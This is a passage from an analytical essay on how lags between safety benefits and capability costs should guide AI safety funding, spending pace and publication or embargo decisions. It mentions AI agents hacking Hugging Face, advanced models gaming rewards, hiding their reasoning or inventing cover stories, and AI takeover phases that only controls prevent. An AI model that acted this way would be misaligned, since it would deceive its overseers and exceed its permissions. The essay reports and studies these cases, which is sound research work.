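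The formula's biggest simplification is that it treats the cost as a fixed number, although much of the harm from a capability gain comes from bringing the deadline closer. Suppose that 50 other safety findings, each worth 10 with a four-year lag, have yet to take effect, and that a capability gain permanently raises *h* by 5%. If people expected the deadline in 20 years, the gain reduces the findings' total value by 3.4. If they expected it in four years, the loss is 6.1, and if they expected it in one year, 3.8. The loss is largest when the expected time to the deadline is about equal to the lag, because with or without the gain, most of the findings would take effect before a distant deadline and few would before a very near one.

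The result also depends on the shape of the lag. With an exponential lag, some of the benefit arrives in the first few months. If the benefit instead arrived after exactly four years and the cost after exactly one, the benefit would outweigh the cost only if the expected deadline were more than 5.9 years away.

The formula also assumes that lags and the deadline are independent. A monitor that researchers can test only on nearly dangerous models will be ready shortly before the deadline, whenever that is. If AI progress speeds up, a lag estimated today at four years may shrink, so the formula undervalues such work when the deadline is near.

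Finally, there may be no single deadline. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) argues that there will be no discrete "AGI moment", and no clear gap between AI that can do expert AI research and the wide use of powerful agents. If so, late safety work might still limit some of the damage. In the example, if effects that arrive after the deadline keep just over a fifth of their value, the finding is worth having no matter how near the deadline is.

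### Slow foundational work or quick applied work?

Short timelines favour work with a large benefit per year of lag. Suppose a funder could spend a whole budget on either foundational research worth 20 with a ten-year lag or applied research worth 8 with a one-year lag, and ignore capability costs for now. The two are equally valuable if the expected deadline is five years away. The last column of the table shows how to divide the budget if returns diminish, so that doubling the money in either area raises its results by about 41%. If *a* is the value of the foundational option and *b* is the value of the applied option, the best share for foundational work is *a*² / (*a*² + *b*²).

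| Expected deadline | Foundational | Applied | Best share for foundational |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 3.3 | 5.3 | 28% |
| 5 years | 6.7 | 6.7 | 50% |
| 20 years | 13.3 | 7.6 | 75% |
| 2 or 20 years, equally likely | 8.3 | 6.5 | 62% |

Uncertainty justifies a mixed portfolio only if returns diminish. If they did not, the funder in the last row should spend everything on foundational work, which has the higher average value. With diminishing returns, the 62% mix is worth 10.6, about a quarter more than foundational work alone. The funder should also lean further towards foundational work than someone planning for a single deadline of five years, because most of that work's value comes from the possibility that there is plenty of time.

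Uncertainty about a project's average lag raises its expected value. With an expected deadline of five years, a project known to have an average lag of five years keeps 50% of its value. A project whose average lag is equally likely to be one year or nine keeps 60%, because the one-year lag would add more value than the nine-year lag would remove. A funder who puts only the average lag into the formula will therefore undervalue projects with uncertain lags, and will underestimate capability costs with uncertain lags for the same reason.

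A funder can do better still by paying in stages and stopping when a project turns out to be slow. Under Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Grant*, for example, longer or more expensive projects may receive later payments only if they make progress. Staged payment works less well for foundational research, which may show little progress for years and still succeed. Some of that research also has to happen in sequence, so a funder who postpones it can't easily make up the time with more money.

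### What funders say about capability costs

In 2023, a potential donor told the Long-Term Future Fund that they would give it $300,000 to $400,000 that day if not for their worry that AI safety was a front for advancing capabilities. One of the fund's managers replied that nobody could honestly promise that a donation would do good, and doubted that any action meant to improve the long-term future had more than about a 60% or 70% chance of doing so. The most obvious way for a grant to do harm was to advance capability more than safety. The managers tried to watch for this, but they also had other goals, and they had not kept good track of which past grants had done harm.

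The manager compared a fund's grants to many tosses of a coin slightly biased towards heads. If each grant has a 60% chance of doing one unit of good and otherwise does one unit of harm, 100 independent grants have about a 97% chance of doing good overall. But if all the grants depend on the same assumption, the chance stays at 60%. The manager thought real grants were highly but not perfectly correlated, and that one very bad grant could outweigh all the good ones. A fund that supports only work suited to one deadline increases this correlation, because a single wrong forecast can make all its grants fail.

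The manager who made the tenfold guess pointed out that refusing a grant can also advance capabilities. Some people who wanted safety jobs were interviewing for capability teams at Anthropic because those jobs were available and offered some security. The first manager agreed that this was true while the fund had little money. With more money, the fund would also pay for newcomers to learn the field, and the first manager expected those grants to advance capabilities more.

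Major funders' published criteria cover the problem in much less detail. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* covers a £15 million fund that the institute launched with other funders in 2025. Reviewers ask whether a proposal is relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether its team can deliver. None of these criteria covers capability costs, though each funder in the coalition may add its own criteria. In 2026, Schmidt Sciences asked applicants for a plausible argument that their work would meaningfully reduce risks from the most advanced AI, but its listed criteria do not include the risk of advancing that AI. Thinking Machines' *Safety Research Grants* gives credit for methods that people can easily apply in many settings. Such methods should produce safety benefits sooner, but any capability uses should arrive sooner too. Reviewers may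 still consider capability costs without a written rule.

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, which closed in February 2026, offered $8 million to $10 million for AI that helps people forecast and reason. The funder recognised that such projects might produce useful training data or encourage developers to pursue higher benchmark scores. It still judged the net effect more likely to be positive because the sums were modest, the projects concerned particular uses rather than fundamental improvements to models, and better-calibrated models should be safer. It also defined the call to avoid encouraging agentic or deceptive abilities. The funder considered the size and direction of the effects but not which would come first.

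Funders also differ on how quickly they want results. In its 2025 *Request for Proposals*, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) offered about $40 million for research in 21 areas. It marked eight as favourites, including tests of AI control and experiments on models that pretend to be aligned. It set a high bar for three others: conceptual work on risk, entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence, and more transparent model designs. Yet it also wanted methods that would still work on superintelligence, and thought these would require fundamental research. It said the list reflected what its reviewers knew well and was not an objective ranking.

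Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* funds work on general scientific questions and excludes near-term product engineering and safeguards such as input and output filters. Its grants last one to three years. If the expected deadline is 3.5 years away, a three-year project has about a 42% chance of finishing in time. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reserves the remaining money in an industry-backed fund for narrow projects on "urgent bottlenecks".

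People can also draw different conclusions from the same forecast. Foresight Institute's *AI Safety Grant RFP* (2025) cites shorter timelines as the reason for funding high-risk, high-reward projects. That makes sense if low-risk projects with modest payoffs could not do enough in the time left and the risky ones can finish in time.

### How fast should the money go out?

A group of researchers built a model in 2022 to calculate how quickly a single funder should spend on AI safety. The funder buys research and influence over AI developers, and invests whatever is left. The model chooses the spending schedule that maximises:

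*U* = ∫ *Q*(*t*) *p*(*t*) e^(−*dt*) d*t*

Here *p*(*t*) is how likely advanced AI is to arrive at time *t*, *Q*(*t*) is the chance that it would go well given the research and influence accumulated by then, and *d* allows for other catastrophes. Returns to research spending diminish steeply, so doubling it makes research grow only 1.23 times as fast. The table shows roughly what share of its capital the funder should spend each year until 2030.

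| Median date for advanced AI | Safety is easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5% |

The modellers estimated that funders were then spending at most 3% a year. The effect of difficulty reverses between the first row and the others because the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, rising little until enough research and influence have built up. If the problem is hard and AI is far off, the funder gains by saving until it can afford to reach the steep part of the curve, but if AI is near, it has no time to save.

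A reviewer who had modelled the same decision as a game between funders thought the general approach was sound for someone who controls the whole safety budget, but that errors made the exact numbers unreliable. One of the modellers replied that the specific error the reviewer had described did not affect the main results. Another reader suspected that increasing spending so quickly would do harm, for instance by giving funders a reputation for wasting money. The model also assumes that the spending does not affect when advanced AI arrives. It therefore leaves out capability costs, and its schedule suits only research that has hardly any.

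Funders have since moved in the direction the model recommends. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and training new people, with over $1 billion on track for 2026. One reason for the increase is that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years. In the formula, this hiring time is part of the lag. Coefficient Giving also has a separate team that plans for transformative AI within the next few years, while its other AI teams hedge across different timelines.

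Two other arguments for spending early do not depend on the deadline. *We need unhobbled donors* predicts that a large wave of new donations will change which projects lack money, and urges individual donors to give before it arrives. A participant in *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* argues that people will be wiser about giving in a year mainly because of what they try in the meantime. This applies especially to estimates of the lags, which will improve only if someone pays for projects and tracks the results.

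### Work that companies would do anyway

The value of a grant also depends on what others would have funded without it. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, a 2026 essay, argues that AI companies pay for safety until another dollar spent on it earns them no more than another dollar spent on capability. They already have commercial reasons to stop their models from doing things that lead to lawsuits or bad publicity, so an outsider who funds the same work mostly replaces work the companies would have paid for. The companies can then spend the savings on capability, though the essay treats this harm as small because their safety budgets are small.

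The argument is about how much sooner funding makes a safety method available. Suppose a funder produces a method two months before a company would have. If the deadline is expected 3.5 years after the method is ready, there is less than a 5% chance that it falls in those two months. The head start is then worth less than 0.5, even if having the method in time is worth 10. If the deadline is expected after one year, the chance is about 15%, so short timelines make such work more valuable, though still much less valuable than work nobody else would do.

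The argument is weaker if companies do the work badly. The essay's author wants people who care about catastrophe to work on safety inside companies, because others might hide a problem instead of fixing it, and so produce deceptive AI. Companies also have little commercial reason to fix some failures. Coefficient Giving expects them to reduce obvious fabrications by default, but to leave subtler errors and biases that do not hurt sales. A funder choosing between two honesty projects could use the same distinction. This distinction also favours some slow work, since companies are unlikely to pay for a theory that may take a decade to produce anything useful.

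### Work that hides warning signs

The essay's second argument is that successful safety work may later reduce the effort put into safety. Visible failures make companies, governments and the public more aware of risk, so they put more effort into safety. That effort reduces the number of visible failures, and then both awareness and effort fall. The author compares this to a thermostat and gives the example of the 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The author says companies have had much stronger commercial reasons to invest in safety since then. If a funder's work had prevented the incident, companies might have invested less.

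This would reduce the later safety benefit without adding a capability cost. Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) describes a related effect that does bring dangerous AI sooner. Wei Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can see it, and assumes they are unlikely to deploy an AI while such a problem remains open. Solving a legible problem removes a reason to wait, which leaves less time to solve the problems they cannot see. Wei Dai concludes that researchers should mainly make hidden problems visible, and move on to others once they succeed.

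Several commenters disagreed. One distrusted any argument that people should avoid a real improvement because others will respond badly to it. Wei Dai replied that people could use the same objection to defend capability research, since a more capable AI also does harm only if someone deploys it too soon or fails to secure it. Another commenter doubted that leaders would delay deployment at all. The Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". If visible problems don't delay deployment, solving them cannot bring it forward by much. Wei Dai acknowledged that solving a visible problem can be a step towards solving a hidden one, as Christiano hoped RLHF would be.

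The two arguments also limit each other. If an outsider solves a visible problem two months before a company would have, deployment happens at most two months earlier.

The deadline formula offers a way to test the thermostat argument. Suppose that a safeguard provides one unit of safety at once, and that other people respond by cutting an equal amount of effort after an average of two years. The safeguard is then worth:

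1 − 1 / (1 + 2*h*)

This is 0.09 with an expected deadline of 20 years and 0.36 with one of 3.5 years, because the shorter deadline may well arrive before the others relax. Safety work therefore keeps some value when time is short, even with a perfect thermostat. But if a failure would have prompted a response worth three units, such as a treaty, preventing it is worth −0.9 at the 3.5-year deadline. The answer depends on how strongly and how quickly governments would respond, and nobody has measured either. The essay treats safety work that prevents warnings as only slightly harmful, partly because small early failures might prompt fixes that prevent the larger ones anyway.

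The author also limits the argument to the period before AI can take over. The essay divides the future into three phases: first AI cannot take over even without special controls, then only controls prevent it, and finally controls no longer work. Controls may hide useful warnings in the first phase but are essential in the second. The author therefore supports research on AI control now but would not yet want companies to use it, and is unsure how long they would need to put it in place.

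That delay is a serious problem for the advice. If controls take a year to install and the second phase is 3.5 years away on average, a company that starts today has about a 75% chance of having them in place in time. A company that waits until the second phase begins will lack them for the first year of that phase. The author does not know when the phase will begin and says it could be soon.

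## How should the lags change what is published, and when?

A researcher who holds back a finding can still publish it next month, but can't reliably take it back once it is out. Hobbhahn and Chan point out that readers and web archives keep copies, and that someone who only remembers the idea can rebuild it. This is a reason to wait when a researcher is unsure. But time spent waiting before the deadline can't be recovered either.

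### When does a delay help?

Suppose a researcher waits a year and then publishes exactly what they would have published today. If the expected deadline is five years away, there is an 18% chance that it arrives during the delay, so the finding's expected benefit and cost both shrink by 18%. The illustrative finding from the last two sections, with a slow benefit of 10 and a quick cost of 6, was worth +0.6 at this deadline, and the delay reduces that to +0.5. With an expected deadline of two years, the finding was worth −0.7. The delay reduces that harm to −0.4, but never publishing avoids it entirely. So if nothing changes during the delay, publishing at once or not at all is always better than waiting.

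A researcher may learn more about a finding by waiting to publish it. Suppose the finding has a 70% chance of being worth +6 and a 30% chance of being worth −10, so publishing today is worth 1.2 on average. If waiting a year would reveal which it is, the researcher could publish only in the good case. With an expected deadline of five years, waiting is worth 3.4 on average, and even a 9% chance of learning the answer is enough to justify it. With the same payoffs but an expected deadline of one year, the chance of learning the answer has to be at least 69%.

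It is hard to learn about a finding's effects while delaying its publication, because the lags before its capability costs and safety benefits both start only when it circulates. The researcher can run more tests, ask experienced colleagues or watch what happens to similar published findings, but none of this reveals the uses that strangers would have thought of. A researcher who is waiting for information should therefore be able to say which test or event would supply it.

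A delay can also help if safety users spend it making the later release less harmful. Computer security has long worked this way.

### The comparison with software flaws

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, long gave the maker of a product 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. If the fix came in time, the team waited another 30 days so that users could install it. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) explain why such disclosure often favours defenders. Programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to most users. Attackers might also have found the flaw on their own, so secrecy might not have protected people for long.

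An embargo delays the harm from a capability gain but doesn't reduce it. If a finding lets developers train a model with half the computing power, nothing safety researchers do during a six-month embargo will stop developers from using it in the seventh month. An embargo is more useful when a finding exposes a particular weakness, such as a way to get past a model's refusals, because the developer can patch the weakness before the details come out.

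Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that the comparison holds even for deliberate misuse, their main subject. Criminals had used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and nobody can patch people's habit of recognising each other by voice. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, repeats their warning and adds that no public benchmark yet measures whether such systems help attackers or defenders more.

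An embargo also fails if someone else makes the same discovery first. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, calculates the chance that defenders with early access are ready before their adversaries obtain an equivalent and before the public release:

P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here 1/μ is the average time defenders need, 1/λ is the average time until adversaries have an equivalent, and τ is the length of the embargo. In one of Commey's examples, defenders need two years on average and adversaries need three months, so a one-year embargo succeeds only 11% of the time. Commey was considering the release of whole AI models, but the formula also fits a finding that safety users receive early. The times in the table are invented.

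| Safety users need | Others find it after | Six-month embargo | One-year embargo | No end date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 years | 35% | 52% | 67% |
| 1 year | 10 weeks | 15% | 16% | 16% |
| 5 weeks | 10 weeks | 67% | 67% | 67% |

If automated research speeds up only the other side, even a permanent embargo rarely works. If it speeds up both sides equally, a short embargo works as well as a long one.

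Software security has begun to make this adjustment. Project Zero now publishes flaws after 90 days whether or not a fix exists, and it will cut the period to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026). Anthropic is moving from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. Its explanation, quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, is that other models are increasingly likely to find a flaw that one model can find. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a five-day embargo on a Linux flaw that lasted only hours because other people had independently found the same kind of flaw. According to industry figures cited in The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities*, the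 average time to exploit a flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 to under seven in 2025, but the median time to finish installing patches recently rose from 32 days to 43.

Research ideas are probably still harder to rediscover than software flaws. In Epoch AI's test, two models failed to match a human-designed training method they had not seen. But a result can be easy to rediscover once people have heard that it works. In 2019, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-2 and compared the delay to responsible disclosure in computer security. Two master's students then built and published their own version to show how little the delay achieved.

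Shevlane and Dafoe think each researcher should ask what the whole field should decide, rather than excuse publication because somebody else will soon publish the same thing. This conflicts with counterfactual acceleration, which counts only the head start. Suppose five groups have the same finding and each expects another to publish within a month. Each group counts only a month of harm from publishing, so all five publish, although together they could have held the finding back for a year. The head start is the right measure for a researcher who cannot influence the other groups. A conference or a large company that sets rules for many researchers should ask what the whole field should do.

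### Who reads it first

A researcher can share work with selected readers instead of keeping it secret or publishing it in full. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) conclude from a game-theoretic model that for AI models useful to both attackers and defenders, what matters is the order in which people get access. Anthropic limited early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that defenders could prepare, according to Anews' *AI firms grow less transparent as models grow more powerful* (2026).

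Hobbhahn and Chan proposed something similar for interpretability findings in 2023. They listed four steps, each with more readers than the one before:

1. A private document for a few people whom the researcher trusts to keep it confidential.
2. A post on LessWrong or the AI Alignment Forum, which probably have the highest share of readers who care about alignment of any public venue.
3. A paper on arXiv, the public archive where most academics in the field look for new work.
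4. A conference paper, which reaches the widest and most varied readership.

They would start findings with high capability potential at the first step and publish the rest widely. They worried most about foundational insights, less about detection methods such as probes, and very little about another example of a known kind of circuit. Findings can spread beyond the step where they start. For example, a popular Twitter thread carried Nanda's work on modular arithmetic well beyond its first readers.

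Whether to stop at the first step depends on how much of the benefit a small circle of trusted readers can deliver by itself. Wider release adds only the rest of the benefit but nearly all of the capability cost. In the running example, with an expected deadline of five years, 5.6 units of benefit and 5.0 of cost arrive in time. If the small circle can deliver more than 10% of the benefit alone, wider release does more harm than good. If the total cost is 1 unit instead of 6, the circle would have to deliver more than 85%. People who think that safety findings typically do ten times as much good as harm should therefore publish most of them, unless a small circle can do nearly all the safety work.

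Hobbhahn and Chan thought limited sharing could do a lot, because they expected most of the direct benefit to alignment to come from a fairly small community working on similar topics. Publication has other advantages, such as outside criticism and a way for newcomers to join. It also has a disadvantage unrelated to capability. Developers can train models to pass a published test for deception without making them honest, so Hobbhahn and Chan suggested keeping some tests in reserve.

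A researcher can also release a finding in parts. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes four levels of disclosure, including one at which researchers announce a result and explain the delay now, then release the materials later. Project Zero has tried a version of this for security flaws. Willis (2025) announced that the team would name the affected product within about a week of reporting a flaw, but withhold the details. Announcing early is safer for flaws than for ideas. A product's name helps an attacker little, but capability researchers ignore most new ideas until somebody shows that one works, so the announcement alone may prompt them to pursue the idea.

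Withholding code does little to slow the strongest developers, who can rebuild it from the paper. Shevlane and Dafoe expect publication to give the most help to people who can apply an idea but could not have discovered it. When the insight is deep, that group may include almost everyone.

### Does secrecy harm a young field?

Leake wanted alignment researchers to share their ideas only in private. Neel Nanda firmly opposed this for interpretability. He thought the field was still bad at its job and needed many more people, including academics excited about capabilities, and that secrecy would get in the way. He did worry about results that directly help capability researchers, but he thought it too hard and too paralysing to track whether somebody might one day build on a general insight.

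Nanda also thought that choosing what to research matters more than deciding what to publish, because if publishing a result would do harm, the researcher should probably have worked on something else. Stephen Casper agreed that it is often better to avoid such work, and added that the people who do it should have no financial stake in the results. This advice depends on researchers foreseeing how a finding will be used, so it helps less with foundational work, where the most dangerous results are also the least predictable.

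Nate Soares agreed that much of Nanda's case held at the time. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, he guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities, and that keeping research private would slow the field's growth. But he expected that if researchers ever understood models well enough to matter, they would find serious capability improvements before they made anyone safe. He thought they would then have to work in private. He favoured a network across organisations whose members share freely with each other and promise not to use what they learn to advance capabilities.

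That change is hard to time because, if capability costs take years to appear, a field that waits for visible harm before restricting publication will act too late. One respondent in Hobbhahn and Chan's survey wanted confidentiality agreements and vetting in place early, since setting them up later would take time when it is most valuable.

A commenter on Soares's post objected that people underestimate the harm of secrecy when they picture interpretability as a search for one big insight. The commenter argued that it also produces tools, which users improve through thousands of small changes, and preferred a world in five years where capabilities were six months further ahead but everybody could easily look inside their models. If the field needs good tools most, a small group can deliver only a small share of the benefit, and the case for sharing findings only within that group is weak.

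### Sharing what models can do

In 2023, Paul Christiano encouraged ARC Evals, the group that later became METR, to share more about what AI agents could and could not do, including its tests, its results and the agents' particular weaknesses. Some people in the safety community thought this would speed up AI. Christiano agreed, and also expected it to draw money into AI, but he guessed that the benefits were five to ten times as large as the harm from speeding up AI.

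He accepted faster AI progress early on in exchange for a safety benefit later. Investors who learn that AI is better than they thought may immediately spend more on it. The benefit comes when developers take stronger precautions and governments respond. He thought these responses depend heavily on how capable developers and governments believe AI to be. Developers already know roughly what their own models can do, so published tests mostly inform everyone else. He also expected slower progress later to offset part of the early speedup, as in his argument about overhang. He called his ratio a wild guess.

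One of his supporting arguments has not held up well. He thought that agents made of language models were unusually safe because people can follow their steps, and that they might become as useful as people before they seriously gamed their rewards. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous* (2026) relays accounts from Axios in which employees of the two companies say that more capable models are better at gaming rewards, and that the most advanced internal ones have sometimes hidden their reasoning or invented a cover story. This weakens his case for improving agents, but it makes information about what they can do more valuable.

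OpenAI made a similar trade in November 2026. It published figures on its pre-training progress while its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for industry-wide limits. The figures may encourage rivals to spend more, but companies would struggle to agree on limits without knowing about each other's progress.

### What companies keep to themselves

AI companies hold back some safety research, though nobody outside knows how much. The 2025 post *On closed-door AI safety research* collects accounts from current and former staff. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote that most of the company's safety work goes unpublished. He was referring mainly to work on practical problems such as abuse and self-harm. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said it publishes most of its work relevant to existential risk. Steven Adler, another former employee, recalled pushback against publishing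 research that drew attention to existential risk. An Anthropic researcher said staff there were generally very free to publish, but weighed how useful a paper would be against the effort of writing it.

Google DeepMind's restrictions are better documented. It introduced a six-month embargo on certain papers and required several approvals before publication, according to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), which relays a Financial Times report. The report drew on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The embargo covers "strategic" papers on generative AI, but the accounts do not establish how many safety findings it delays.

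Counting published papers cannot show how much research companies keep private. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. It found that public AI research of all kinds, not only safety, declined somewhat from 2023 to 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, perhaps partly because of a turn towards products. Safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers on generative AI, compared with 12% of the universities'. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-risk areas such as medicine, finance and persuasion. The companies may have neglected these areas or kept their results private.

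Companies also delay test results. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reports that Google released a short report on Gemini 2.5 Pro's tests three weeks after making the model publicly available. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1, according to Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI*. In October 2026, RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль вместо безопасности*, relaying Reuters, reported that Anthropic reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new outside evaluators, and that OpenAI usually removes confidential information. OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of a report on the Hugging Face incident, though the researchers said their main conclusions remained.

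Some reasons for holding work back are harmless, such as the time it takes to write a good paper. Others are commercial. A company may want to be known as the only safe one, or may not want to publicise a problem it has not solved. A former OpenAI policy researcher said it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution. A rule like that delays warnings more than methods, although others may need the warnings first.

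### The cost of withholding

When a company keeps a dual-use finding secret, it often prevents the safety benefit rather than the capability cost. The company can still use the finding to make its own models more capable, so part of the capability cost arrives without delay. Other companies get the safety benefit late or not at all, and their researchers may spend months repeating the work.

Suppose that five companies are equally likely to build the first AI able to cause a catastrophe, and that one of them has a method that would prevent the catastrophe but keeps it secret for six months. If the expected deadline is 3.5 years away, there is about a 13% chance that the deadline falls in those six months, and an 80% chance that the dangerous AI then belongs to a company without the method. Secrecy therefore has an 11% chance of leaving the first dangerous AI without the method. With an expected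 deadline of one year, the chance is 31%. This assumes that the other companies would have used the method at once, which is optimistic if it is expensive.

Secrecy may help safety in one way: if companies cannot copy each other's methods, each has to build its own safety team, which may then understand the methods better. Building a team takes time, so this argument is weak when the deadline is near. A more direct remedy is for companies to share findings privately. In March 2025, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. The public description of the agreement does not appear to cover methods for making models safer.

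### Release, staged release or no release

The order of a finding's effects is not enough to decide how to publish it, because their sizes and the deadline also matter.

| Expected pattern | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits first, with a small cost | A fix for a well-measured failure | Release at once |
| Benefits first, with a larger cost later | A solution to superposition | Release if the deadline will probably come before the cost, otherwise share with trusted readers |
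| Costs first, with a larger benefit later | A general account of how models work | Stage the release, and widen it if progress needs more people and the deadline is distant |
| Costs first, with a benefit that is smaller or too late | A more efficient design with a vague safety use | Do not release |
| Both together | A training method that also makes a better product | Decide by size, since an embargo delays both |

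The second row is the easiest to get wrong because an early safety benefit will make the release look like a success for years, and by the time the cost appears, nobody can withdraw the finding. The decision in the fifth row depends mostly on whether companies would soon find the method anyway for commercial reasons. If they would, holding it back mainly delays its use by people who care about safety.

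When a finding's pattern is unclear, it is sensible to share it with trusted readers first, because the researcher can add readers later but cannot remove them. The researcher should also set a date to reconsider the decision. Without one, a temporary delay can easily become permanent, even for a finding that others need.
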